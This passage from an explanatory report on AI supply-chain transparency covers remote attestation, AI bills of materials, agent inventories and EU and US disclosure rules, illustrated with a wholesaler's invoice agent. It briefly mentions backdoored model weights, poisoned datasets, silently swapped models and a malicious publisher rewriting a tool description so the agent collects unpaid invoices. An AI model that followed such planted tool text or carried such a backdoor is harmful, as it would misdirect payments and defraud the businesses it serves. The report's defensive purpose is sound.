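Suppose the supplier moves the invoice agent to protected servers at a large cloud company, an auditor publishes the expected measurements, and a signed record covers the fine-tuning. The wholesaler could then confirm which base model the agent uses and check that the approved weights are still in use. An unannounced update would change a measurement, and the wholesaler's software would stop sending invoices until someone had reviewed the update.

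The arrangement could also show who else can read the invoices. If the auditor finds that the software neither stores them nor sends them elsewhere, the supplier's own staff can't read them without changing the software or attacking the hardware. The arrangement could limit thefts like the one from Drift, too. At present the wholesaler's supplier holds a token that opens the mailbox from any machine. The wholesaler could instead keep that token on its own gateway, which would check the hardware's report and then pass on one invoice at a time.

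Remote attestation would not make the agent better at its job. A backdoor in the approved weights would still work, and a forged email with a new account number would still fool the agent. The wholesaler would therefore still need a person to approve changes to bank details.

A small wholesaler probably can't persuade a supplier to rebuild its service this way or pay an auditor to read the code. But it could choose a supplier that already runs its model with a provider such as Tinfoil or Privatemode, and ask the supplier to check the provider's reports automatically and keep the results. That would give the supplier good evidence of which model its provider is running. The wholesaler would still have to trust the supplier about the rest of the agent's software, which would run outside the provider's protected servers.

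## What does an AI bill of materials contain?

Even a supplier that can't offer remote attestation can list what its agent contains in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM).

The AI bill of materials (AIBOM) grew out of two kinds of document. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019 as short reports on a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which explain how a dataset's creators collected it and what it is for. Both are written in ordinary prose. An AIBOM puts similar information into fixed fields that software can search and compare, although some fields may hold only a link to a model card.

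The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on the general concept in June 2025, in the German agency BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 they followed it with a detailed, voluntary list of minimum elements. The list sets out what organisations can reasonably expect an AIBOM to contain, and the agencies will probably revise it as AI develops, according to the French agency ANSSI's page for the list, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). These fields are meant to supplement those in an ordinary SBOM, because an AI product is also software.

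### The G7's 50 fields

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorted the fields into seven groups, which it calls clusters:

| Cluster | Fields | What a buyer would look at first |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (about the AIBOM itself) | 10 | Author, signature, date of the last change |
| System | 9 | Components, data flows, use of customers' data |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, lineage, hash, licence |
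| Datasets | 10 | Provenance, sensitivity, hash, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software the system needs to run, including its tools |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, uptime and speed |

Several of these fields match questions the wholesaler already has. The data-flow field covers the outside services the system calls, so it should include the bank-details lookup. The data-usage field can link to documentation on whether the supplier uses customers' data to improve its model.

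Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi K2.5. An AIBOM that followed the list would have given customers that name at launch, because the model's description covers its lineage, including the model that was fine-tuned. The producer field can also list every company that took part in the training.

The dataset fields are less precise about synthetic data. They cover the methods used to create it, so a supplier could write "generated by a language model" without naming the model. The wholesaler would have to ask for the name, because unwanted traits pass most easily between models that share a base model.

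Two of the group's choices matter particularly for agents. The first is that an AIBOM's author should mark the model's hash as unknown if they don't have the model's files. The suppliers of most commercial agents couldn't follow a stricter rule, since they rent GPT, Claude or Gemini and never see the weights. But this means that the field that would identify the exact model will be marked unknown for most agents.

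The other choice was to leave out a separate field for the system's autonomy. The group recognised that such a field could help a buyer judge how much damage a compromised system might do, but omitted it because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. An agent that drafts payments for a person to approve could therefore have almost the same AIBOM as one that sends the money itself. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises companies to monitor this point as the use of agents grows.

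### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 list doesn't specify a file format. Suppliers can use either of the two existing formats for ordinary SBOMs, since both now cover AI.

OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026 by a software security non-profit, treats a model as a component, much like a software package. Its sample entry for the open-weight model Qwen-7B lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face as the supplier. Models often have no version numbers, so the entry uses a commit hash, which identifies one state of the model's online repository. If the repository contains several quantised copies, each can have its own entry. Separate entries would let a buyer see which copy a supplier claims to run, and the service could later be tested against that claim.

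CycloneDX lists datasets as data components and describes their sources, selection and processing. The model's entry can include a structured model card with test results, technical limitations and ethical considerations. Suppliers can also describe prompt templates. The guide's model card has no heading for autonomy.

SPDX, a project of the Linux Foundation, added support for AI in version 3.0. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how an open group of contributors extended the format with 36 fields for AI and datasets. SPDX groups these fields into two profiles. The AI profile covers a model's architecture, training and performance, and the Dataset profile covers where data came from, how its creators processed it and who may use it. Models and datasets are separate entries, joined by relationships such as "trained on", so two models that share a dataset can point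 to the same entry.

SPDX 3.0 also has an optional autonomy field, which records whether a system can act without human involvement. Its value can be yes, no or no assertion. These options are too coarse for the wholesaler's agent, which can mark invoices as ready to pay on its own but should need a person's approval to change bank details.

| | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A component with a built-in model card | A package with its own AI profile |
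| Datasets | Data components | Packages with their own Dataset profile |
| Autonomy | No heading in the model card | Yes, no or no assertion |

Both projects are working on better support for agents. OWASP CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected the standards body Ecma to approve it in December. This version is due to record what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval. A separate record would show what the agent has done, so a buyer could compare the two.

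SPDX is at an earlier stage. In January, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1, for testing only, and warned that some features might change or be removed. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists security for agents among the plans for the second candidate.

### How suppliers produce an AIBOM

Some tools build an AIBOM from a model's public repository. ALOHA, for example, does this for models on Hugging Face and writes the result in CycloneDX format. A supplier could run it on the invoice agent's published base model, but the AIBOM could be no more complete than the information the publisher had put in the repository.

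Other tools, such as AIBoMGen, the platform that signs its own records, collect the information during training. But developers have to train their models on AIBoMGen to use it. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that fits into a company's existing process. The tool takes settings and test results from MLflow, a common program for tracking training runs, and adds information from GitHub, Kaggle and Hugging Face. If one source lacks the information for a field, the tool tries the next. It then writes an AIBOM in SPDX 3.0 format.

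Some fields, such as a model's limitations, need prose, which AIGen has a language model write after reading the code and documentation. Pepe and colleagues tried the tool on eight open-source projects and rated the 124 fields it filled in. They judged 59% to be perfect and 32% to be good with minor omissions. The other 11 or so fell short. Settings and test results copied from MLflow were consistently perfect. The language model did worse. It occasionally invented details, and the code and documentation often contained nothing about a model's limitations. A buyer should ask which fields a language model wrote and whether anyone checked them.

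All three tools mainly cover models and their training, so the invoice agent's supplier would still have to describe the system prompt, the connectors and the data flow between them, either by hand or with a tool designed for agents.

### Inventories designed for agents

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a format that concentrates on what an agent is allowed to do. It links to an existing SBOM or AIBOM for details of the software and model, then adds fields for the agent's authority:

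- Tools: who publishes each one, its description, its permissions and side effects, and how risky it is.
- Autonomy: how much the agent may do without a person, which actions need approval, and whether there is an emergency stop.
- Memory: what the agent stores, how sensitive it is and how long the agent keeps it.
- Credentials: how much access they give and whether the agent needs all of it.
- Logs: whether they would allow someone to reconstruct an incident.

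Suppliers can mark a field as unknown, and can give a hash of the system prompt instead of its text. The buyer could still tell from the hash that the prompt had changed, but only if the supplier updated the file.

Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents. Seven of them combined high autonomy with high-risk tools, which the researchers treat as a reason to review an agent first rather than as proof that it is unsafe. They also made 33 changes to the files, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified every one. This was an easy test, because each change was to a field that the software compares. The software would not detect a tool that a supplier added without updating the file.

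The AgentRiskBOM paper also scores how many of 16 capabilities each type of inventory covers. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, compared with 1.5 for an AIBOM and 1 for an SBOM. But 13 of the 16 are agent features that AgentRiskBOM was designed to cover, and AIBOMs get no credit for autonomy even though SPDX 3.0 has a field for it. The comparison is better evidence of what the older formats leave out than of how well AgentRiskBOM works.

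The format's overall risk score also calls for caution. When Dutta and Moharir recalculated it with a second formula, the two versions ranked the agents similarly, but their labels, such as "moderate" or "high", matched only 46% of the time. They recommend using the score to decide what to review first, not to certify an agent.

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes a narrower inventory for MCP servers, the Semantic MCP-BOM. It lists each tool's name, description and inputs, and marks high-risk inputs. It also records whether data enters or leaves through the tool, and where the tool has checks or approval steps. An entry for the bank-details lookup would include the description that a malicious publisher could rewrite to collect unpaid invoices.

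SkillFortify, Bhardwaj's scanner, can also write an inventory for skills, called an Agent Skill Bill of Materials, in CycloneDX format. It reads the skill's files or an MCP server's configuration, so anyone who has these can produce the inventory without the publisher's help. For a hosted agent, the supplier would normally be the one who has them.

Chu proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that covers the whole agent. It requires the name and version of the model and of each tool, as well as the system prompt's hash and author. Optional fields include a hash of the agent's initial memory and the date of each tool's last security review.

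Chu also suggests that when nobody outside the developer can hash a model's weights, the model's provider could issue a signed certificate that ties the model's name to a particular version of its API. A website's certificate ties its address to a public key in much the same way. A buyer could check the signature without seeing the weights. This would be better than a field marked "unknown", because the provider would be signing a specific claim. But a dishonest or careless provider could still serve a different model behind the certified API. The certificate also wouldn't show that the agent's supplier sends its requests to that API rather than to a cheaper one.

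| Inventory | Status | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| G7 minimum elements | Voluntary government guidance | Suppliers need a separate file format |
| CycloneDX | Ecma standard; version 2.0 announced | Several, including ALOHA |
| SPDX 3.0 | Published specification | Several, including AIGen |
| Agent Skill Bill of Materials | Research proposal that uses CycloneDX | SkillFortify, which is open source |
| AgentRiskBOM | Research proposal | A prototype that checks, scores and compares files |
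| Agent Bill of Materials | Research proposal | A template and a checker, but nothing that fills in the fields |
| Semantic MCP-BOM | Research proposal | Part of the paper's own test environment |

An earlier version of SPDX is an international standard, and ISO/IEC has drafted a new edition that includes the AI and Dataset profiles. A buyer that wants a file other companies' software can read should therefore ask for CycloneDX or SPDX, with the information about the agent's authority added.

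### An AIBOM for the invoice agent

Suppose the wholesaler asks its supplier for an AIBOM and then adds what it knows itself. It has already restricted the agent's permissions and routed the lookup service through its own gateway. A short version, with invented details, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Invoice agent 4.2 | Stated by the supplier |
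| Base model | An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, with its publisher and commit hash | Stated by the supplier |
| Hash of the fine-tuned weights | A string of 64 characters | Stated by the supplier |
| Base model's training data | No entry | Known unknown: the supplier doesn't know |
| Fine-tuning data | Past invoices from the supplier's customers | Stated by the supplier |
| Hash of the fine-tuning data | No entry | Known unknown: the supplier withholds it |
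| Synthetic data | A larger model, named by the supplier, labelled the invoices | Stated by the supplier |
| System prompt | A hash and the date of the last change | Stated by the supplier |
| Memory | Notes about vendors, kept for 12 months | Stated by the supplier |
| Mail connector | Can read only the address where invoices arrive | Checked by the buyer |
| Vendor database | Can read records and mark invoices as ready to pay; can't change bank details | Checked by the buyer |
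| Lookup service: definition | A hash of the approved description and schema | Checked by the buyer |
| Lookup service: code | No entry | Known unknown: it runs on the publisher's machines |
| Human approval | A person approves every change of bank details | Checked by the buyer |

The wholesaler checked the two sets of permissions by logging in as the agent, and it uses its gateway and database for the other two checks. The supplier couldn't have filled in these permissions reliably because each customer decides which ones to grant.

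The wholesaler could mark the hash of the fine-tuned weights as checked only if the supplier moved the agent to protected hardware that reported the same hash. Until then, the entry is still useful because the supplier can't easily substitute another file if it later has to show an auditor which weights it was running.

CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information also helps the wholesaler decide how to respond to each of the three known unknowns. The supplier has the fine-tuning files and could hash them in minutes, so the wholesaler can reasonably press for that field. Pressing the supplier about the base model's training data would achieve little, since only the model's publisher has that information. While the lookup service's code remains unknown, the wholesaler can rely on its regular tests with known accounts.

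The status column is the wholesaler's own addition, but CycloneDX 2.0 is due to include something similar. Each claim would be recorded with who made it, the method and evidence behind it, and a date, and the same file could hold both a supplier's answer and an auditor's. The date matters because some results go out of date sooner than others. The gateway checks the lookup service's definition whenever the agent loads it, but the login test result is valid only until somebody changes the agent's permissions.

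## Does an AI bill of materials tell a buyer anything useful?

Half of the 14 entries in the wholesaler's AIBOM are claims by its supplier. Even so, a complete and accurate AIBOM would help a buyer quickly find which of its agents contain a model or dataset that turns out to be faulty. It would not show whether the supplier is running the model it listed, or whether that model is safe. Most AIBOMs that a buyer could generate today are far from complete.

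### What publishers fill in

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) for 97,940 of the 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, keeping only those with more than 100 downloads. More than four-fifths of the selected models generate text. An open-source tool from OWASP's GenAI Security Project collected what it could from each model's page and files and wrote the results to a CycloneDX file.

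The tool also gives each file a score out of 100. It sorts the fields into five categories, each worth a set number of points:

Score = P × Σ (points for the category × fields filled in / fields in the category)

P is a penalty for missing fields. A file that lacks two or three critical fields loses 10% of its score, and one that lacks four or more loses 20%. A file that lacks five or more fields from a second, "important" group loses another 5%.

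| Category | Points available | Average share filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts, such as name, version and licence | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% |
| Links to other sources | 10 | 68.02% |

These averages add up to about 57 points, and the penalties reduce the mean score to 54.31. No model scored above 68.7.

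The score measures only whether a field is filled in, so a publisher that named the wrong training dataset would score as well as one that named the right one. Every model earns 20 points for the required fields, which are complete in every file because they describe the file itself, such as its format and serial number, rather than the model. Nearly all the files also had a description of the model, but only 211 of those descriptions went beyond placeholder text.

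The fields that matter more to a buyer were often empty. The files listed a dataset for 38,542 models (39%) and a licence for 73%. Only 17% described technical limitations, and 10% had a safety-risk assessment. The autonomy field was empty in every file.

Some of these gaps probably come from the tool. Seven model-card fields, including intended use, were also empty in all 97,940 files, which is hard to believe because describing intended use is one of a model card's main purposes. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may have affected which fields it filled in. The empty autonomy field is also less worrying, because a model takes no actions by itself and the company that builds an agent around it can better describe the agent's autonomy.

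The invoice agent's supplier could document the parts it made itself much better than these files do, because it has the information. For the base model, it would usually have to rely on what the publisher had written. Models with a link to a research paper were better documented. A dataset was named for 65% of them, compared with 35% of the others. A supplier could reasonably take that into account when choosing a base model. The overall score is a poorer guide, because many of the top-scoring entries were quantised or republished copies of well-known models, and the score doesn't show whether a copy is faithful to the original.

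### Six questions for an AIBOM

A buyer would use an AIBOM to answer particular questions, and a file with a high score might not help with any of them.

| Question | Could a complete and honest AIBOM answer it? | Can today's AIBOMs? |
|---|---|---|
| Do we use the model that someone has just found to be faulty? | Yes | Often for open-weight models, less reliably for hosted ones |
| Does our model descend from a barred supplier's model? | Yes | Sometimes |
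| Did a tainted dataset go into it? | Yes, if the tainted data is a dataset with its own entry | Rarely |
| Has someone swapped the model? | No | No |
| Does the model have a backdoor? | No | No |
| Has a tool changed? | Only up to the last update | Rarely |

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is most useful for finding which agents use a faulty model. Suppose researchers announce that a certain release of an open-weight model tends to accept forged bank details. A company with 20 agents could search their AIBOMs for that release in minutes instead of writing to 20 suppliers. Every AIBOM that Erfan and colleagues generated included a name and version. A match would not prove that an agent had the fault, since fine-tuning might have weakened it, but the company would know which agents to test or pause first.

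As with SBOMs, concluding that no agent is affected is much harder. If each of the 20 AIBOMs had a 90% chance of listing every model its agent used, the chance that all 20 were complete would be about 12%. A hosted model's listed name may also cover several versions that the provider released without announcement.

A company that bars certain suppliers needs to know both who sold a model and which earlier models it came from. Friedman and Leiserson therefore recommend separate fields for a model's supplier, its original creator, and the models it was derived from. But precise lineage is hard to record when a developer has merged several models or retrained one extensively. Nearly all the Hugging Face files named a supplier, but none of the fields that Erfan and colleagues counted recorded a parent model.

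Software can apply such rules automatically. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) demonstrated a system that read a model's AIBOM before running the model and refused it because of its licence, even though the model was signed. The invoice agent's supplier could write a similar rule about lineage, but would have to decide how to handle missing entries. A rule that rejected every model without a stated licence would have rejected 26,300 of the 97,940 on Hugging Face.

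A tainted dataset is easiest to trace when it has a name, a version and a hash. If someone discovers that a published collection of sample invoices contains poisoned examples, a supplier can search its bill of materials for that collection. Poisoned web pages are harder to trace because an entry such as "public web text" would not show whether a developer had collected them.

Even an honest supplier's AIBOM can't reveal a swapped model, because the supplier may not know that its cloud provider sends some requests to a cheaper one. The AIBOM does give the buyer or an auditor something to test against, such as the hash to expect in a hardware report. The supplier may also not know that the base model it downloaded has a backdoor. Once someone discovers the backdoor, the buyer can search its AIBOMs for that model.

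A buyer could spot a changed tool by comparing two versions of an AIBOM, but only after someone had updated the file. The wholesaler's gateway would catch the change sooner, so the wholesaler has little reason to rely on an AIBOM for this. None of the fields in the Hugging Face study covered tools, and most formats that describe tools in detail are still research proposals.

### The case for AIBOMs

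Friedman and Leiserson's June 2026 memo is the fullest recent argument for AIBOMs. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, at CISA and another agency, and is a committed advocate of the idea. The memo's practical argument is that both suppliers and buyers could respond faster to newly discovered problems. A supplier that keeps an accurate inventory can tell its customers whether they are affected, even if it never shares the inventory with them.

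A record of past versions could also help a buyer find the cause of a failure. The law firm Foley (2026) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose inspection system starts missing defects after the vendor updates the model. The cause could be corrupted training data, a tampered model, a flawed open-source component or an outside service the vendor never disclosed. Without a record of the components and updates, the manufacturer may not be able to tell which. If the invoice agent started making mistakes one Monday, the wholesaler could compare that day's AIBOM with the previous one and check the changes first.

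The memo's economic argument is that buyers can't reward careful suppliers if they can't distinguish them from careless ones. Better information would give suppliers a reason to avoid poorly sourced models and data. This seems plausible, but only if buyers can compare the entries and have some reason to believe them. Otherwise a supplier that honestly marks five fields as unknown could look worse than one that fills them with guesses. A buyer that ranked suppliers by a completeness score would encourage them to guess.

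Friedman and Leiserson also see value in recording what a supplier doesn't know or won't disclose. They argue that suppliers should keep a field for training data even when it will usually be empty, because an explicit gap may pressure developers to disclose more. In the meantime, a buyer can compensate for a gap it knows about, as the wholesaler does by regularly testing the bank-details service.

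Friedman and Leiserson are much more critical of the G7's list of minimum elements. The original US list for SBOMs, from 2021, set a baseline that a supplier either met or didn't. The G7 describes its elements as "not mandatory", so a supplier could leave out most of them and still call the result an AIBOM. They also find some of the fields too open-ended. One supplier might reasonably describe its "security controls" in a single sentence and another in a 40-page document, and software couldn't compare the two.

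This criticism is fair, and it matters most to a company with many suppliers, which needs to search all their files in the same way. As a replacement, the memo's draft legislation lists 21 fields for officials to consider, 12 about datasets and nine about models. A full SBOM would accompany these fields and cover the software that connects an agent to its tools. A shorter list should be easier to enforce, but this one has no field for an agent's permissions or its system prompt, so the wholesaler would still have to ask for these separately.

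Friedman and Leiserson also acknowledge that an AIBOM describes what a system is built from and can't fully capture its state or behaviour at a particular moment. Agents worsen this limitation because they call outside services, receive authority from users and may exist only for the length of one task. They concede in the memo that AIBOMs don't significantly improve a customer's security by themselves, and that the benefit comes from using them to respond to new information. Schleifer (2026) reports in *Software Transparency Is Changing* that Friedman also discussed in a podcast that November how knowing what is inside software is only the beginning.

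### Can a buyer believe what suppliers write?

The best evidence comes from *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which a team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory designed an AIBOM with ten categories of information. The team tried it on the laboratory's own generative AI platform and filled one in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many entries relied on publishers' statements that the team couldn't verify, and others required information that nobody had published. Filling in the forms by hand also took too much work to do for many models. The team concluded that even a complete AIBOM isn't enough to understand a system's security, because a list of components doesn't show how they might combine to create a weakness.

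Nathanson and colleagues suggested several improvements that a buyer could adopt now. Each entry could include its source and the author's confidence in it. Developers and deployers could get separate questions, since a deployer can't describe training data it has never seen. Each question could also come with the reason for asking it and what the reviewer should do with the answer, and if a buyer can't say what it would do with an answer, it probably doesn't need the field.

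The team then replaced much of the form with automated tests of the model's files. In a trial with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, the software blocked one file in an unsafe format and another in which the team had altered a single byte. Test results are better evidence than a publisher's statement, but they cover only some of the fields. The tests don't yet cover tools, and they require the model's files, so the wholesaler would have to ask its supplier to run them on the invoice agent's model.

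The law is a buyer's main protection when nobody can test a supplier's claims. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a supplier could be in breach of contract if its product doesn't match its bill of materials. That gives suppliers a reason to be truthful, but only where someone is likely to find a discrepancy.

### Secrets and missing databases

The fields on training data will often be empty for the models that most commercial agents use, because developers treat that information as a trade secret. Even if marking these gaps eventually persuades developers to disclose more, it doesn't yet help a buyer choose between two agents that both run on GPT, since both would have the same gap. It could help a buyer choose between base models, because a few developers, such as IBM, disclose much more than the rest.

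A more serious objection is that models have no mature vulnerability database. AIBOM software can already check an agent's ordinary packages against existing databases. Radanliev and colleagues matched 181 known vulnerabilities to 6,520 software components from 17 data-analysis workflows. About 96% of the matches were correct, and the system found about 91% of the vulnerabilities it should have found. But these flaws were in software packages, which an SBOM would also list, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can check a model's weights in the same way.

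A small buyer could manage without a database of faulty models. Public warnings about particular models, such as CrowdStrike's findings on DeepSeek-R1, are still rare enough for one person to read them and search a few dozen AIBOMs by hand. That would not work for a large company with thousands of agents, or if such warnings became as common as those about ordinary software flaws.

### AIBOMs that update themselves

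An AIBOM can go out of date soon after the supplier writes it. No published study appears to measure how quickly this happens, but changes to the MCP Registry give a rough idea. Bharti found that 11.9% of its entries changed within 30 days. At that rate, if changes are independent and evenly spread, an agent with ten such tools has a 26% chance of at least one entry changing within a week and a 72% chance within a month. Many of these changes would be harmless, but the buyer wouldn't know that without checking.

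*TAIBOM* (2025) argues that because AI systems keep changing, an AIBOM must be able to change with them without someone regenerating it each time. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed attempt to do this. Its system records the software environment when a job starts, after the job's packages load, and just before the job writes its output. It combines the three records, so the final list includes packages that the job fetched while running. The system also assesses whether a known flaw matters in that environment, since it may not if the job never runs the vulnerable code.

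The new system scored 98.6% for reproducibility, compared with 87.4% for the best of three existing tools. The score measures how closely a job's output, software environment and vulnerability findings match when someone runs the job again. The team devised this score, and the other tools don't produce vulnerability findings, so the comparison favours the new system. On exact output matches alone, the new system scored 96.4% and the best existing tool 72.1%. Monitoring used about 4% of processor capacity.

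These results are encouraging for ordinary software but show little about agents. The tests used three data-analysis tasks (anonymising records, processing tables and fitting simple statistical models), none of which involved a language-model agent. "Agentic" in the title refers to the monitoring programs, which follow set policies and don't learn. The system can flag a problem for a person to review, but the team has not yet built the part that blocks jobs automatically.

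On the invoice agent, such a system could detect when the supplier started using a new software package. It would probably not notice if a cloud provider substituted a different model, because the software on the supplier's own machines would stay the same. The wholesaler would also depend on the supplier to run the monitor and pass on the results.

Frequent updates still take up people's time. In the evaluation with 17 workflows, automation cut the average analyst time per check from 110 minutes to 41. If checking an agent also took 41 minutes, a company that checked 20 agents every week would spend about 710 hours a year. The evaluation was done under controlled conditions, and Radanliev and colleagues leave studies of real-world adoption to future work. Reviews would take less time if the supplier sent a new AIBOM only when the model, system prompt or a tool changed, and the buyer reviewed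 only the differences.

### Has an AIBOM ever changed a decision?

There appears to be no documented case of an AIBOM changing a purchase or speeding up the response to a real incident. The trial at Johns Hopkins is the closest thing to a published field test, and it led the team to put more effort into automated tests. Mikhalev's system did refuse a model, but in a demonstration Mikhalev set up.

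Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024) describes a US Army request for ways to produce AIBOMs automatically. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry group SAFECode, says AIBOMs are most routinely used for risk management and incident response. Security Magazine gives the example of a company that searches its AIBOMs after learning of a critical flaw in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. That would work, but an SBOM would be enough, because PyTorch is an ordinary software package.

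The lack of cases is only weak evidence that AIBOMs don't help. The G7's list of fields is only months old, and companies rarely publicise how they chose a supplier or handled an incident. A searchable list of models would be most valuable in an emergency like Log4Shell that involved a model's weights, and none has happened yet. For now, a buyer has good reason to ask for an AIBOM if the supplier can produce one cheaply, but little reason to pay much more for an agent that comes with one.

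The wholesaler can also test how useful its AIBOM would be before an emergency. It could pick a model or software package and ask the supplier whether the invoice agent uses it, as if someone had just found a fault in it. A supplier that answers correctly within an hour probably keeps a searchable inventory. If the answer takes a week, the supplier may have written the AIBOM for the sale and not looked at it since.

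## What can contracts and law make suppliers disclose?

A supplier has more reason to answer a buyer's questions truthfully if a regulator can fine it, or a customer can sue it, for a false answer. EU law already makes developers of general-purpose models document them, and will soon require records from the makers of high-risk AI systems and most software products. Most of this information goes to regulators or to companies that build agents, so a company that only uses an agent usually has to get it through a contract. The US government relies mainly on its power as a customer to make suppliers disclose information.

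### What the AI Act gives each company

Under the EU's AI Act, the publisher of the invoice agent's open-weight model is the provider of a general-purpose model, the agent's supplier is the provider of an AI system, and the wholesaler is the deployer.

Since 2 August 2025, a developer that releases a general-purpose model in the EU has had to give documentation to companies that want to build on it. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, its licence, and the type and provenance of its training data. The developer may withhold trade secrets, so the description of the data can be quite general. It must also publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

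The wholesaler's supplier might not be entitled to the documentation, because the Act exempts most open-source models from the duty to provide it. The exemption covers models with a free licence and public weights, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of exempt models must still publish the summary, which may be all the supplier gets.

A supplier that builds on a closed model is better placed to get information about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, which commits them to answer reasonable requests for further information from companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days. The wholesaler couldn't make such a request itself, but a buyer whose agent runs on GPT or Claude could ask its supplier to make one.

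A company that modifies a model can also become a model provider. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on invoices would use far less, but Cursor far exceeded the threshold when it trained Composer 2. Cursor would therefore probably count as a provider in the EU, although it would have to document only its own changes.

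The Act's most detailed documentation rules apply to high-risk systems, which are either used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, or part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider must record how it developed and tested the system, which pre-trained models and third-party tools it used, and where the training data came from. It must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of those models and tools that gives it the information and technical access it needs.

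That file is for the authorities. The deployer receives instructions for use, which explain the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight and logs. The instructions have to describe the training data only "when appropriate".

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with sensitive purposes and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that providers will follow, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, according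 to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A supplier could therefore start selling a hiring agent in November 2027 and not have to document it fully until it significantly changed the agent's design.

Matching invoices is not on the Act's list of sensitive purposes, so the wholesaler would not receive even the instructions for use. The wholesaler could also accidentally become a provider under the Act if it used a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, because that would change the agent's purpose to a high-risk one. It would then have a provider's duties, including documenting a model it had never seen.

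Buyers should expect contracts that prohibit high-risk uses. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidance that would apply the high-risk rules to an agent platform unless its supplier consistently excludes those uses in its documentation, marketing and contracts.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's SBOM

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of software and connected devices to draw up an SBOM. It must be machine-readable and cover at least the top-level dependencies, which is much less than CISA's 2026 baseline sets out. The SBOM provisions don't mention models or datasets.

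A manufacturer must give the file to a market surveillance authority that makes a reasoned request, but can decide whether to share it with customers. The Act generally doesn't cover services that customers reach only through a browser or an API. It would cover the invoice agent's hosted part only if the supplier also sold software for the wholesaler to install and that software needed the hosted part to work.

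| EU duty | Who receives the information | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of a general-purpose model | Companies that build on the model; authorities on request | Since 2 August 2025 for new models |
| Summary of training content | The public | Since 2 August 2025 for new models |
| Technical file for a high-risk system | Authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Instructions for a high-risk system | The deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
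| SBOM | Authorities on request | 11 December 2027 |

### Supplier statements to the US government

After the SolarWinds attack, the US government decided to standardise how it judged the security of its software suppliers. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-22-18. It told agencies to obtain a signed statement from the supplier before using certain third-party software. The requirement lasted a few years, and private buyers could have used it too.

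CISA published a common form for these statements in 2024. A senior executive had to confirm that the company built its software in a secure environment, checked it for vulnerabilities and kept provenance records for its own code and third-party components. If a supplier had already signed the form, a private buyer could ask for a copy.

OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) called the old rules "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argued that they distracted agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks and failed to address insecure hardware.

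The first complaint is partly fair. A signed form can't keep an intruder off a build server, and there appears to be no published evidence that the forms prevented any attacks. But Vought gave no evidence that they had failed. Unlike a private buyer's questionnaire, the forms also exposed suppliers to the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly makes a false statement to win federal business can owe three times the government's losses.

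The withdrawal may also create more paperwork for some suppliers. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes a shift from uniform requirements to a separate approach at each agency. A supplier that sells to ten agencies could now receive ten different sets of questions.

Agencies may still use the old form, and may write contracts that require an SBOM on request. For cloud services, Vought advised them to ask for an SBOM of the "runtime production environment", the software that is running. Any buyer of a hosted agent could copy that wording, since an SBOM made at the supplier's last release may leave out later changes.

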